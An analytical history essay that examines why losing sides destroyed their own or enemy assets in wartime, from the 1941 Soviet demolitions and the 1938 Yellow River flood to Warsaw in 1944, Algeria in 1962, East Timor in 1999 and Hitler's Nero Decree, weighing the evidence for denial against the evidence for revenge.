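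The Germans got within about 19 miles of Moscow but never took it, and nobody fired the charges. In July 2005 workers found more than a ton of explosives in the foundations of the demolished Moskva Hotel, close to the Kremlin. UPI (2005) reported that the explosives had decayed and had no detonators. Somebody had either removed the detonators once the danger had passed or never installed them. Reuters' *Workers find WW2-era explosive at "Moscow" hotel near Kremlin* (2005) describes the explosives as intended for use if German troops took the city.

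Fischer compares the plan with the burning of Moscow in 1812, which he takes Tsar Alexander to have ordered. No such order survives, however, whereas the 1941 plan was ordered but never carried out. The Soviet case shows much more clearly that denial is conditional on the enemy's advance. While the Red Army held Moscow, a factory there was worth more to the Soviet Union intact than in ruins. If the city were about to fall, the government would lose the factory anyway, so blowing it up would sacrifice only what it might be worth after liberation. So c falls sharply for the government just as the enemy arrives, but not for the people who have to go on living in the city.

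A leader who wanted to punish the Muscovites would have had little reason to spare their water supply, which suggests that the motive was denial. Restraint before a city falls does not prove this by itself, because a vindictive leader might also wait until the last moment.

### The flood on the Dnieper

Blowing up the Dnieper dam was much more dangerous than destroying a factory, because people lived downstream. In mid-August 1941 two German tank divisions approached Zaporizhzhia, and the main Soviet forces crossed to the east bank of the river. JMHUM blames the retreat on panic, since the Germans had no advantage in the area. On 17 August Stalin signed a secret order to destroy the power station's equipment and blow up the dam.

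The NKVD team set off about 20 tons of explosives the next evening. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories*, the explosion tore a gap more than 100 meters long and 20 meters high, and the river downstream rose by as much as five meters. Mikhail Pervukhin, the official in charge of Soviet power stations, wrote in his memoirs that the explosion was meant to stop the Germans from crossing and to destroy as many of their men and as much of their equipment as possible, so denying them electricity was only one of the aims.

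Nobody seems to have warned the people in the path of the water. One witness remembered cries for help all night and people climbing trees. A public warning could have alerted the Germans, but the secrecy also led to Red Army deaths. Babel reports that the explosion killed Soviet soldiers crossing the dam and that the water flooded Soviet units downstream. Blowing up the dam did cut the Germans off from part of the city for a while.

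The Soviet government published no death toll, and estimates differ by a factor of more than 30. A 1942 German report estimated about 3,000 deaths. The historian Volodymyr Linikov told RFE/RL that this was probably close to the truth, and called figures of 80,000 to 100,000 "absolute fabrications". But another RFE/RL report, which Task & Purpose republished as *Russia has sabotaged Ukrainian dams before*, attributes an estimate of 20,000 to 100,000 deaths to most historians, and Babel gives the same range for soldiers and civilians together.

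The lower figure looks more credible. German officials had an interest in blaming the Soviet government for as many deaths as possible, so they are unlikely to have deliberately understated the number, although they may have missed some of the soldiers. The higher figures span a wide range and aren't based on a count, so they would need better evidence. Even 3,000 deaths is a great many for a demolition that delayed the Germans only briefly at the river and for about a year at the power station.

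### Burning villages in winter

Three months later Stalin applied scorched earth to places that the Germans had already taken. He and the chief of the general staff, Boris Shaposhnikov, signed the Soviet high command's Order 0428, often called Order 428, on 17 November 1941. The German historians Hartmann and Zarusky printed the full text in *Stalins „Fackelmänner-Befehl" vom November 1941* (Stalin's "Torchmen Order" of November 1941). Stalin and Shaposhnikov noted that the German army was short of warm clothing and had moved into villages near the front. They wanted to drive the Germans out into the fields to freeze.

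The Soviet high command ordered the complete destruction of every settlement within 40 to 60 kilometers behind the German front line and 20 to 30 kilometers on either side of the roads. Aircraft and artillery were to bombard the villages, and scouts, skiers and partisans were to attack them with explosives and bottles of fuel. Each regiment was to form squads of 20 to 30 men to destroy settlements. Commanders were to recommend the boldest men for medals, and the high command wanted a report every three days on how many settlements had been destroyed.

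Stalin wanted to deny the Germans shelter, which the villagers needed just as much. He and Shaposhnikov wrote that the Germans usually threw the inhabitants out, in which case the villagers had already lost their homes, at least for the winter. But if villagers were still living there, a Soviet squad that burned the village would leave them in the snow along with the Germans. The order required retreating units to take civilians with them when they burned villages behind them, but this didn't help people already under German occupation. Counting burned settlements probably made matters worse, because a commander could improve his report by burning villages where no Germans were staying.

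Tank Archives (2015), a blog of translated wartime documents, includes a unit order from two days later in which the commander planned to use incendiary bottles against German tanks and to burn enemy-held settlements. The order suggests that the policy reached the front quickly, but it doesn't show how many villages burned.

Order 0428 was meant to deprive the Germans of shelter, but a forged version makes it look like a different kind of crime. In the forgery, Stalin tells the squads to wear captured German uniforms and leave survivors who can report "German atrocities". Hartmann and Zarusky found no trace of this passage in a copy of the original or in two Russian editions of the order, though Soviet partisans did sometimes wear German uniforms, as commandos on several sides did. The earliest use of the passage they knew of was in a 1995 book by Fritz Becker, and far-right writers have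 since used it to cast doubt on German war crimes.

Hartmann and Zarusky quote Stalin's biographer Dmitri Volkogonov, who granted that the burnings might have caused the Germans great trouble. Volkogonov asked whether the order owed more to military usefulness or to thoughtless cruelty, and answered that people had never counted for Stalin. His answer describes indifference rather than spite. If Stalin gave almost no weight to the villagers' losses, c was close to zero, and a small military advantage was enough to justify burning their homes.

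### The Yellow River in 1938

Chinese commanders had caused a far greater disaster three years earlier, also for the sake of denial. After losing Nanjing in December 1937, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government moved up the Yangzi River to Wuhan. By early June 1938 Japanese troops were advancing west along a railway toward the junction at Zhengzhou, where they could turn south for Wuhan. Muscolino, in *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, explains that the Nationalists expected Wuhan to fall within days if the Japanese reached Zhengzhou. The government might not have had time to escape, and China would probably have had to surrender. Chiang's officers proposed breaking the Yellow River's dikes so that the flood would cut the railway.

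Chinese troops failed twice to open the dike at Zhaokou, then dug through another at Huayuankou. The water came through on 9 June 1938, when the Japanese were less than 50 kilometers away. The authorities warned only the people living nearby because they feared the Japanese would hear of the plan and advance faster. Many farmers were reluctant to leave their wheat, which was ripe in the fields or waiting to be threshed.

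The flood stopped the Japanese advance on Zhengzhou. The Japanese then attacked along the Yangzi with ships and infantry, and took Wuhan in October, after the government had left. Some scholars credit the flood with delaying the fall of Wuhan by several months and giving the government time to move to Chongqing. John Haymond, writing for HistoryNet, judged that a delay of a few months was never worth the cost. Whether it was worth it depends partly on whether China would have surrendered without the flood. The Nationalists feared it would, but they had already lost one capital and kept fighting.

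Estimates of the dead from the Yellow River flood vary less than those for the Dnieper. HistoryNet and The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) put the toll at more than half a million. A 1948 Chinese study, which Muscolino uses, gives 893,303 dead and 3,911,354 displaced in three provinces. HistoryNet puts the displaced at only "more than a million", which may cover just one province, since the 1948 study gives 1,172,639 for Henan alone.

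The 1948 figures are less exact than they look. Investigators compiled them after years of war, and the death rates are suspiciously similar across provinces. In Anhui, the water covered 49 percent of the farmland, and 4.5 percent of the population of the affected counties died. In Jiangsu, it covered only 14 percent of the farmland and displaced far fewer people, yet the death rate was also 4.5 percent. The investigators may have applied an assumed rate where they could not count the dead. Muscolino describes the statistics for Henan as the most detailed. The death rate there was 4.8 percent, and in Weishi County more than a quarter of the population died.

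It is also hard to say which deaths to attribute to the flood. Many people drowned, but far more died of hunger and disease over the following months and years, and engineers did not return the river to its old course until 1947. A famine in 1942 and 1943 killed some two million people in Henan, according to the description of Muscolino's book *The Ecology of War in China* (2015), and nobody can separate its victims neatly from those of the flood. Propaganda confused the numbers further. The Nationalists blamed the flood on Japanese bombing and claimed that 12 million peasants were living on flooded land, whereas the later estimates in Wikipedia's *1938 Yellow River flood* range from 5 to 6.1 million.

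If the flood delayed the fall of Wuhan by the full four and a half months that passed after the breach, then on the 1948 figures about 200,000 people died for each month of delay. Chiang had no apparent wish to hurt these people, and his reason for breaking the dikes was about as defensible as a reason for scorched earth can be. But a defensible motive does not limit the harm, because a leader who believes the nation's survival is at stake can justify an enormous loss for a small improvement in its chances, especially if the loss falls on peasants whose lives the leader does not value highly. The Nationalist leaders knew the flood would do great damage, and they went ahead because they thought national survival mattered more.

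## What have losing sides destroyed when it could no longer help them?

Russian, Soviet and Chinese leaders wrecked their own cities and farmland while they still hoped to avoid defeat. It is harder to find people who kept destroying things after that hope had gone. Four of the best-known candidates are Napoleon's attempt to blow up the Kremlin in 1812, the German demolition of Warsaw in 1944, the campaign of a settlers' underground army in Algeria in 1962, and the burning of East Timor in 1999. The people responsible usually had other reasons besides revenge, though all four cases look like revenge at first sight.

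### Napoleon and the Kremlin

The fire of September 1812 did not destroy the Kremlin, and Napoleon ordered his men to fortify it. After leaving Moscow in October, he ordered Marshal Mortier, whose corps was still there, to burn the liquor stores, barracks, public buildings and Kremlin palace, and to blow up the Kremlin itself. Mortier was to smash any muskets and gun carriages left behind, but spare the Foundling Home.

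Mortier ran short of time. The explosions destroyed one tower and badly damaged three others, along with the wall and part of the arsenal. The Palace of Facets, a 15th-century banqueting hall, caught fire. The bell tower of Ivan the Great, the tallest structure in the city, survived almost unharmed, though the church beside it collapsed. Napoleon nevertheless announced in his next army bulletin that the citadel and the first palace of the tsars no longer existed.

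Napoleon gave up very little by ordering the demolition. He was so short of horses that he would probably have had to abandon much of the gunpowder anyway, and the Kremlin belonged to his enemy. Mortier's men ran some risk by waiting, but they also guarded the rear of the army. In the rule given earlier, c was close to zero, so even a weak reason would have been enough.

Napoleon did have a military reason to destroy the Kremlin, which was a fortress with an arsenal that the Russians were about to get back. French engineers had also blown up part of Vienna's walls in 1809, after Napoleon had beaten Austria, so wrecking an enemy's fortifications when leaving was close to routine. But a palace is a poor military target. Napoleon may have hoped to frighten Tsar Alexander into negotiating, but he attached no new demand to the threat, and Alexander had already ignored his letters. Anger at being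 ignored better explains why he targeted the palace.

But Napoleon had not accepted defeat. He still had a large army and was looking for somewhere to spend the winter. The Kremlin is therefore evidence that a frustrated commander will add some revenge to a military demolition when he sacrifices almost nothing by doing so. It is weaker evidence of what leaders do once they know they have lost.

### Warsaw after the rising

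On 1 August 1944 the Home Army, the main Polish resistance force, rose against the Germans in Warsaw. Soviet and Polish troops took Praga, the part of the city east of the Vistula, in mid-September but got no further, and the insurgents surrendered on 2 October. Getter's *Straty ludzkie i materialne w Powstaniu Warszawskim* (Human and Material Losses in the Warsaw Rising) puts German losses at 17,000 dead or missing and 9,000 wounded. Polish historians' estimates of the Polish dead range from 150,000 to 200,000.

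In the terms of Warsaw's surrender, the Germans promised to spare private property and public buildings, including those of historical value. A week later, on 9 October, the SS general Erich von dem Bach told the German Ninth Army that he had an order from Hitler, passed on by the SS chief Heinrich Himmler, to destroy the city completely. Wójcicka (2023), in *Zastraszający przykład dla całej Europy* (A Terrifying Example for All Europe), describes how engineers of the Technische Nothilfe, a German emergency corps, spent more than three months blowing up an almost empty city. Squads of arsonists and demolition men destroyed what was left of the ruins. The Germans destroyed two palaces, the city's archives, the Krasiński library, a power station and the waterworks.

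More than half of the destruction of Warsaw in 1944 came after the surrender. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), a state body that investigates Nazi and communist crimes, estimates that the Germans destroyed about 25 percent of the buildings west of the Vistula during the rising and another 30 percent afterwards. Wójcicka's figures are a little higher, at 25 to 30 percent and 35 to 40 percent. A 1948 survey found that 84 percent of the buildings in the western part of the city had been damaged or destroyed over the whole war. That figure includes losses from the siege of 1939 and the razing of the Jewish ghetto in 1943.

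Germany could hardly spare the engineers, explosives and trains it used in Warsaw. The Germans shipped out at least 45,000 wagonloads of loot, according to IPN's *9 października 1944 r. Heinrich Himmler, Reichsführer-SS, wydał rozkaz całkowitego zburzenia Warszawy* (2023), but they could have taken the furniture and machinery without burning the houses.

Defence probably doesn't explain the destruction of Warsaw, although Hitler had declared the city a fortress, the Soviet army was just across the river, and defenders do sometimes level buildings to get a clear field of fire. The best evidence is a telegram that Ludwig Fischer, the German governor of the Warsaw district, sent to his superior Hans Frank on 11 October. Fischer reported that von dem Bach was to level the city while the war was still going on, unless the needs of the fortress stood in the way. Fortification was thus a possible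 reason to leave buildings standing. The prosecution used the telegram at Fischer's trial after the war, where Roehr (1945), a lawyer, confirmed that an order for total destruction existed and described how the city's notaries had tried to save the property registers. Burning libraries does not help a garrison, soldiers holding a river line in winter need shelter, and the fortress fell within hours in January 1945.

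Wygoda's *Kamień na kamieniu. Zniszczenie Warszawy po Powstaniu Warszawskim* (Stone upon Stone) quotes Himmler as wanting Warsaw to disappear from the earth and serve only as a transfer point for army transport. His men were to raze every building to its foundations except for technical installations and railway buildings. The transfer point explains why he wanted to keep those, but not why he wanted the rest destroyed, since an army can unload trains next to a library.

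Denial explains much of the industrial damage. Getter describes a German program of dispersal, evacuation, disabling and destruction. The Germans began it in Praga before losing the district and completed it in the western part of the city after the surrender. They removed machinery, then blew up the factory buildings. With the Soviet army so close, this was ordinary scorched earth. Denial also explains the damage to the power station and the waterworks. It might explain the destruction of housing, which Soviet troops could have used, but it doesn't explain the destruction of the archives.

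Hitler had another reason at the start. According to the National WWII Museum's *Warsaw Burning*, he and Himmler ordered on 1 August that the city be leveled as a "terrifying example" to the rest of Europe. Such a warning can make sense for a power that occupies many cities and expects trouble in them. This one did not work very well, since Paris rose on 19 August and Slovakia ten days later, although the Germans had not yet carried out most of the threat. By October they had killed so many people in Warsaw that demolishing the empty buildings could have added little to the warning, and they had fewer capitals left to frighten. Breaking the surrender terms may even have weakened the warning. Other cities might have become less willing to revolt, but any that did would have learned that surrender would not save them.

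The Germans had also wanted to get rid of Warsaw long before the rising. Moorhouse's *The German View of the Warsaw Rising 1944* describes plans from 1940 to reduce it to a provincial town with German settlers. The version that the architect Friedrich Pabst presented that February would have shrunk the city to seven square kilometers and forced out its Jews and most of its Poles. According to IPN, the Germans postponed the work because they were losing the war. Himmler told Hitler that the rising was "a blessing", and that destroying the Polish capital would largely solve the Polish problem for their children. This long-term aim of conquest makes no sense for somebody who expects to lose. Either Himmler still believed in a German future in the east, or he was using the language of conquest to justify something he wanted to do anyway.

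The language of revenge is just as easy to find. An SS war correspondent, in a dispatch reprinted from The Times as *reducing the city to runs* (1944), called the destruction a punishment unlike any a great city had ever suffered. A German radio reporter quoted in *City a Heap of Ruins*, an October 1944 newspaper item, instead stressed the danger the rising had posed to the German rear. Both were describing the fighting, when there was still an enemy in the city. Heinz Reinefarth, one of the SS commanders, mixed the two motives in a newspaper interview that November, after the surrender. He said that his men had removed a source of danger and that Warsaw had brought Germans misfortune for centuries.

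IPN's *80 lat temu Heinrich Himmler nakazał całkowicie zburzyć Warszawę* (80 Years Ago Heinrich Himmler Ordered the Complete Demolition of Warsaw) concludes that the demolition had no military justification and was revenge on a disobedient city. That is too sweeping for the factories but about right for the libraries, archives and palaces. A wish to erase Poland as a nation probably mattered as much as anger about the uprising. Either way, the Germans wanted to harm the Poles and gained nothing in the war by doing so.

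### The settlers' secret army in Algeria

The Organisation armée secrète (OAS, Secret Army Organisation) was a far-right underground army of about 3,000 people who wanted Algeria to stay French. It formed in February 1961, and many of its members were military deserters or European settlers. A year later, the French government was close to a ceasefire with the National Liberation Front (FLN), which was fighting for independence. The OAS's leader, the former general Raoul Salan, responded on 23 February 1962 by ordering a general offensive in the cities, including attacks on the French security forces.

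The day after the ceasefire began on 19 March, OAS mortar bombs killed about two dozen people in a crowded square in Algiers. If Muslims had retaliated against Europeans, the French army would have had to step in, and the fighting with the FLN might have started again. On 23 March OAS men killed French conscripts in Bab El Oued, a working-class European district, and the army sealed off the district and attacked. On 8 April more than 90 percent of voters in mainland France approved the agreement with the FLN, and later that month the police caught Salan.

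All this killing still served a purpose. The OAS was gambling for resurrection, hoping that enough bloodshed would wreck the ceasefire. The plan failed partly because the FLN mostly held back its supporters, and partly because the OAS lost whatever sympathy it had left in the army when it shot at French soldiers.

By June there was little hope of keeping Algeria French, since the country was due to vote on independence on 1 July. OAS commandos burned schools, hospitals and public buildings, and some members talked of leaving the country as the French had found it in 1830. On 7 June they set fire to the library of the University of Algiers and destroyed several hundred thousand books. Nobody could have expected this to bring back the French army. French scholars had built up the library over decades, mainly for European students, so the OAS was destroying its own community's work.

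Yet even burning the library may have served as a threat. Jean-Jacques Susini, one of the remaining OAS leaders in Algiers, was negotiating with Algerian representatives for an amnesty and for guarantees to Europeans who stayed. He suspended attacks around the beginning of June during the talks, and the library burned within days of that truce running out. On 17 June he reached an agreement, and the OAS in Algiers largely stopped its campaign. If the fire was meant to press the Algerians to settle, it was coercion in Schelling's sense. But it is doubtful that Susini controlled all the commandos, which makes it harder to believe he planned it this way.

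In Oran, Algeria's second city, the OAS rejected the agreement. On 25 June, six days before a vote they could not win, its men set fire to the fuel tanks at the port. They were not defending the city or holding out for better terms, and most of the commandos left for Spain within days. They may have wanted to deny the fuel to the new state, but they were no longer fighting a war in which that could matter. Of the four cases, this is about the closest to pure vindictive destruction.

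The settlers suffered much of the harm. Hundreds of thousands fled in 1962, and the OAS campaign made it much harder for those who stayed to live beside their Muslim neighbors. In Oran, OAS bombs had killed hundreds of Algerians in May and June. On 5 July, during the independence celebrations, some Europeans fired on FLN troops, and soldiers and civilians then massacred between 95 and 365 people, most of them Europeans. The men who had burned the port were mostly safe abroad by then, and c had been small for them because they were leaving anyway.

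### East Timor and the warning to other provinces

Indonesia invaded East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, in 1975 and annexed it the following year. In January 1999 President B. J. Habibie unexpectedly offered its people a choice between autonomy and independence. They voted on 30 August, and on 4 September the United Nations announced that 78.5 percent had chosen independence. Over the next few weeks Indonesian soldiers and the militias they supported wrecked about 70 percent of the territory's buildings and drove some 250,000 people into Indonesian West Timor. Most estimates of the number killed during 1999 fall between 1,200 and 1,500.

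*Chega!* (2005), the report of East Timor's truth commission (CAVR), concluded that Indonesian commanders, up to the highest level, had planned and controlled the violence. Some of the planning began before the vote. On 5 May, the day Indonesia signed the agreement to hold the ballot, the army's deputy chief of staff ordered a plan for evacuation in case independence won. A leaked memo of 3 July, attributed to the government official H. R. Garnadi, suggested destroying important facilities during a withdrawal. Tono Suratman, the army commander in East Timor, told an Australian interviewer that everything would be destroyed if the independence side won.

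Before the ballot, threats like Suratman's were coercion: they gave people a reason to vote for autonomy. The coercion failed. Carrying out the threat afterwards could not change anyone's vote, so the commanders must have had some other reason for doing it.

They may still have hoped to keep the territory. Indonesia's highest assembly did not accept the result until October, and officers could have cited chaos and a mass flight to West Timor as evidence that the vote was unfair or that the territory needed Indonesian troops. But people who expect to keep a province do not usually burn most of it, and that hope became much less realistic after 12 September, when Habibie agreed to let in foreign peacekeepers.

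The other explanation is that the army was warning provinces with independence movements of their own, above all Aceh and Papua. It can be added to the rule with one more term:

Δp·V + s·h + Δq·L > c

Here Δq is how much the leader thinks the destruction will lower the chance of another province breaking away, and L is the value the leader puts on keeping that province. Suppose the generals thought that burning East Timor would cut the chance of losing Aceh from 20 to 15 percent, and they valued keeping Aceh at 600 units. The warning would be worth 0.05 × 600 = 30 units to them. If c was below 30, they would have burned East Timor even if they neither hated its people nor hoped to keep it.

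A warning like this makes most sense for a loser who will stay in power. Indonesia had lost a province of fewer than a million people, but its government and army remained intact, so L was large. A government that is losing its whole country has no other province to warn, and L falls to nearly zero for its leader unless they care about what happens after they are gone.

The army had a strong motive to warn Aceh and Papua, but there is little direct evidence that it intended the destruction as a warning. Hitler stated the purpose of his "terrifying example" in an order, whereas nobody has produced an Indonesian order that mentions Aceh or Papua. The army also blamed the violence on Timorese who were angry at losing the vote, and the militias drove out most foreign journalists. Both facts count against a deliberate warning, though people in Aceh knew the army well and would hardly have needed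 one explained. If it was a warning, it did not discourage them much. In November 1999 hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Aceh's capital to demand a referendum of their own.

In response, the United States and other countries suspended military cooperation with Indonesia. The country was in an economic crisis, and the threat to its foreign loans helped push Habibie into accepting the peacekeepers. The generals may not have expected such a strong response, since other governments had tolerated the occupation for 24 years.

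Revenge is most convincing as an explanation for the final killings. On 20 and 21 September, as the peacekeepers were landing in Dili, soldiers of the Indonesian army's Battalion 745 withdrew along the road from the east of the island and shot civilians they met on the way. They could no longer influence the vote or keep the territory. They also would not have needed to shoot passers-by to deter the Acehnese, because people around the world had already seen Dili burning. Some of the house burning was probably revenge too, but looting, habit and orders to clear out the population could account for much of it.

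### What is left for spite?

All four losers were mainly trying to hurt others, not their own people. Napoleon aimed at the Russian state, Himmler at the Poles, the OAS at Algerian Muslims and a French government it regarded as treacherous, and the Indonesian army at people who had voted against it. The OAS also did great harm to its own community, but mostly through recklessness. In March 1945, by contrast, Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans themselves needed to live.

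The destroyers also gave up little that they expected to keep. An army loses little by burning a library in a country it is about to leave. The main exception is the German engineers in Warsaw, whom the army could have used elsewhere. These cases are therefore better evidence that losers will take revenge when it requires little sacrifice than that they will sacrifice a lot for it.

Knowing when a losing side decided to destroy something is not enough to establish its motive. The Germans had drawn up plans to shrink Warsaw four years before they razed it, and Indonesian officials were discussing destruction two months before the vote. Napoleon and the OAS seem to have decided much later. A plan makes a sudden fit of rage a less likely explanation, but people can also plan revenge, and an army can have sensible reasons for demolitions it decides on quickly.

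Instrumental reasons don't explain reasonably well the destruction of the Kremlin palace, Warsaw's libraries and historic buildings, the fuel tanks at Oran and perhaps some of the books in Algiers, and part of the killing and burning in East Timor. This list is a judgment, and someone who gave more weight to the warning to Aceh, or to Himmler's plans for Poland, would include less.

Leaders did not always order the destruction that could no longer help their side. Hitler and Himmler ordered the razing of Warsaw, and Napoleon ordered the razing of the Kremlin. But the men who burned the port at Oran had rejected a settlement made by one of their leaders, and Battalion 745 was still killing people more than a week after the Indonesian president had agreed to let the peacekeepers in.

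## Was Hitler's demolition order of March 1945 denial or punishment?

On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of anything on German soil that the advancing Allies could use. The Americans had captured a bridge over the Rhine at Remagen twelve days earlier, and Germany's last offensive, in Hungary, had just collapsed. The text of the order, which historians call the Nero Decree, is about denying resources to the Allies. The usual view is that Hitler was punishing the Germans for losing the war, but most of the evidence for this comes from Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who had good reasons to make Hitler look vengeful.

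### What Hitler ordered

In the English translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler’s “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)*, Hitler begins by arguing that the nation's struggle for existence requires every means of weakening the enemy and preventing further advances. The German original, in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“ Befehl (Nero-Befehl)*, uses the weaker verb *behindern*, which means to hamper the advances rather than prevent them.

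Hitler ordered the destruction of all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations, and of other material assets, if the enemy could "somehow" use them to go on fighting, either at once or in the foreseeable future. The army was to destroy military targets, transport and communications. The Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, were to destroy industry and supplies, which removed industry from Speer's control. Hitler also cancelled all orders to the contrary.

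One would expect a denial order to limit destruction to things the enemy could use, but the word "somehow" makes that limit almost meaningless, since an army can find some use for nearly anything. A waterworks matters far more to a town than to the troops passing through it. Stalin's resolution of October 1941 spared Moscow's water supply and sewers, but Hitler's order made no such exception.

Hitler did not write in the order that the Germans deserved the destruction. He mentioned the population only once, to warn that the enemy would stop showing it any consideration when retreating and would leave only scorched earth behind. "Scorched earth" therefore refers to what he expected the Allies to do to Germany. He also assumed that the Allies would retreat, and he wrote about recapturing lost territory as a practical matter.

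Other orders went further. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, a record of the postwar trial of the leading Nazis, Speer listed food and clothing stores among the things the Gauleiters were to destroy. The army was to wreck bridges, railways, locomotives and ships to create what one decree called a traffic desert. On 23 March Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi Party's central office, ordered that people in the threatened regions in the west and east be evacuated to the middle of the country. Speer told the court that millions would have had to walk there, with no arrangements to feed them.

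Hitler had given a military reason for the evacuation a few days before the decree. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, recorded on 14 March, in *The Goebbels Diaries*, that Hitler mainly wanted to keep men fit for service out of enemy hands, which was denial applied to people. Goebbels did not know where to put all the evacuees.

### Why Hitler rejected paralysis

The most revealing part of the decree is about factories that the Germans had "paralyzed" instead of destroying. Speer explained the term earlier in his testimony, also published by the Nuremberg Trials Project. As in the Soviet retreat of 1941, the aim was to disable a plant without ruining it. Engineers removed certain essential parts and hid them undamaged so that the owners could put them back later.

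Speer had used Hitler's own optimism to argue for sparing industry. In the late summer of 1944, when Hitler wanted to destroy the Minette iron mines on the western border, Speer told him that Germany could not do without the industrial areas it was losing, so it would have to recapture them, and they would be worth recapturing only if they were intact. Destroying the mines would therefore have meant admitting that the war was lost, and Hitler left them alone.

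In March 1945 Hitler rejected this argument almost point by point. He wrote that it was a mistake to think Germany could reuse intact or briefly paralyzed installations after recapturing them, because the Allies would wreck them as they retreated. He may have felt that Speer had tricked him. In January the French press had reported on the reconstruction of industries that the Germans had not destroyed, and Speer had drawn heavy criticism for it.

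Destroying a factory had little military advantage over paralyzing it by removing some of its parts. Both would stop production at once. Destruction would stop it for longer, but this would matter only if the war lasted long enough for the Allies to get a paralyzed factory running and use what it made. Speer had estimated in 1944 that captured industries would be useful to the Allies only after about nine months. In a memorandum of 18 March 1945, he gave the German economy four to eight weeks before its final collapse. If he was even roughly right, it hardly mattered to the Allied armies whether they captured a steelworks intact, paralyzed or in ruins.

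Whether a power station was blown up or only paralyzed mattered a great deal to the Germans who lived nearby. Suppose the station is worth 100 units to them and there is a 10 percent chance that the German army will recapture it. If Hitler was right about the Allies, they would destroy it anyway in that case, so German demolition would make no difference. In the other 90 percent of cases, the Allies stay and the inhabitants need electricity under the occupation. Blowing up the station instead of paralyzing it therefore means an expected loss to the inhabitants of 0.9 × 100 = 90 units. The case for paralysis grew stronger as Germany's prospects worsened.

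Hitler's argument covers only the 10 percent. He may have left out the rest because he would not admit in writing that Germany might lose, or because he did not care how Germans would live if it did. His rejection of paralysis is therefore good evidence that he was indifferent to the survivors, but he could have been indifferent without wanting to hurt them.

### What Speer heard on 18 March

The evidence that Hitler wanted to hurt the German people comes mainly from a conversation on the evening before he issued the decree. Speer had asked Hitler in a memorandum not to let anyone destroy factories, mines, power stations or transport as the fighting moved into Germany. He wrote that if the enemy wanted to destroy the nation's means of life, the enemy would have to do it.

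Speer described Hitler's answer in a letter he wrote to Hitler on 29 March. According to the letter, Hitler had told him that if the war was lost, the nation would be lost too. There was no need to consider what the people would require for even the most primitive existence, and it would be better to destroy those things. Hitler had said that the nation had proved the weaker one, and that the future belonged to the stronger nation in the east. He had added that only inferior people would be left after the fighting, because the good ones had died.

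In the earlier rule, a leader who thinks this way counts c, the loss to the home side, as nearly zero. Hitler seems to have been more than indifferent to that loss, since he thought it *better* to destroy what the survivors would need.

The letter's date makes it more credible. Speer wrote it only eleven days after the conversation, while Hitler was still in power, and it would have been reckless to attribute an invented speech to the man he was writing to. He added "unless I have misunderstood you", which may have been courtesy or real doubt. But Speer testified that Hitler refused to accept the letter, so Hitler may never have read this account of his words. The court received the letter as an exhibit for Speer's defense.

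Speer also testified that Hitler had told a meeting of Gauleiters in the summer of 1944 that if the Germans lost, they would have been too weak and would have failed the test of history. He named a fellow defendant, Baldur von Schirach, as a witness. The statement sounds much like Hitler's remarks of March 1945. But in 1944 Hitler wanted the men he was addressing to fight harder, and telling them that the weak perish was one way to motivate them.

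Speer was on trial for his life when he testified, and he had a motive to portray Hitler as vindictive, because that made it seem he had saved Germany from greater destruction. He told the judges that he had rendered a last service to the workers of Germany and the occupied countries. Jason Dawsey, in the National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*, warns against treating him as a hero, since he had served Hitler faithfully for years and had been heavily involved in exploiting slave labor.

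Speer's own statements also conflict. In the letter he assured Hitler that until 18 March he had believed with all his heart in a good end to the war. Yet he had told Goebbels on 14 March that the war was more or less lost economically, and he later testified that he had planned in February to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into his bunker's ventilation. The assurance in the letter was almost certainly a lie. Flattering Hitler was a sensible way to make him listen, but it means that Speer wrote the letter for effect, not simply to record what he thought.

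*Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine* (Schwendemann, 2003) drew attention to a forgotten memorandum that Speer also dated 18 March, on defending Germany at its eastern and western rivers. Nothing like it appears in the extracts he read to the court, where he presented himself as trying to spare the nation further sacrifice. If he was proposing drastic measures to hold the two rivers, he was also helping to prolong the war, and he might have wanted to save factories partly because the army needed what they made.

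None of this shows that Speer invented the remarks. Goebbels's diary confirms the dispute and largely matches Speer's later account of his own side of it. According to Goebbels, Speer kept saying that he would not lift a finger to cut the German people's lifeline. But on 27 March Goebbels recorded a different reply from Hitler than the one Speer reported, which was that the leadership would bear the responsibility anyway, and that the point now was to bring the struggle for the people's existence to a successful conclusion.

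Goebbels was not a neutral witness either. The writer Rolf Hochhuth's introduction to the German edition, *Tagebücher 1945* (1977), describes him as dictating more for posterity than for the present, and Goebbels would have had reason to leave out any remark that the Germans deserved to perish. Hitler may also have spoken differently to each man, since Speer had just told him that collapse was certain, while Goebbels was asking him for a speech to raise morale.

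### The case for each reading

According to the introduction to the decree in German History in Documents and Images, a collection of the German Historical Institute, Hitler presented the destruction as a military necessity but intended to destroy the German population as punishment for its defeat. Dawsey similarly argues that Hitler had judged Germany a failure as a nation. This view fits the timing, because Hitler issued the decree one day after Speer had told him in writing what the destruction would do to the population. It also explains why he included supplies that civilians needed. If Speer reported him correctly, Hitler gave punishment, or something close to it, as his reason.

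According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's “Nero Order” of 19 March 1945* (2025), the historian Ulrich Schlie attributes the decree to fanaticism, a loss of reality, and Hitler's equation of his own fate with that of the Germans. Equating the two fates supports the punishment reading, since a man who thinks the nation should end when he does will see no point in saving its power stations. The loss of reality supports the denial reading, because someone who has lost touch with the facts may sincerely expect to win.

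One reason to read the decree as denial is that little of it was new. In 1944 Hitler had planned to demolish industries in France, Belgium and the Netherlands if the Allies took them. By 14 September of that year he had ordered the ruthless destruction of everything in Germany that lay in the enemy's path, and the main Nazi newspaper had announced a scorched-earth policy. He therefore gave much the same order six months before he is supposed to have turned on the Germans for losing. However, the earlier demolitions do not prove a military motive, since they included the razing of Warsaw.

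Hitler was also still talking about a reversal. On 27 March he told Goebbels that it was two seconds to midnight and that the best they could achieve was a last-second turn of fortune. His hopes rested on new jet fighters and a political crisis among the Allies. Three days later he said that he had reinforced the west with about 150 battalions and expected to close the gaps in the front within eight to ten days. Goebbels suspected that Hitler privately thought otherwise, but he also wrote that Hitler sometimes seemed to be living in the clouds. The reinforcements also suggest that Hitler was not just pretending to hope.

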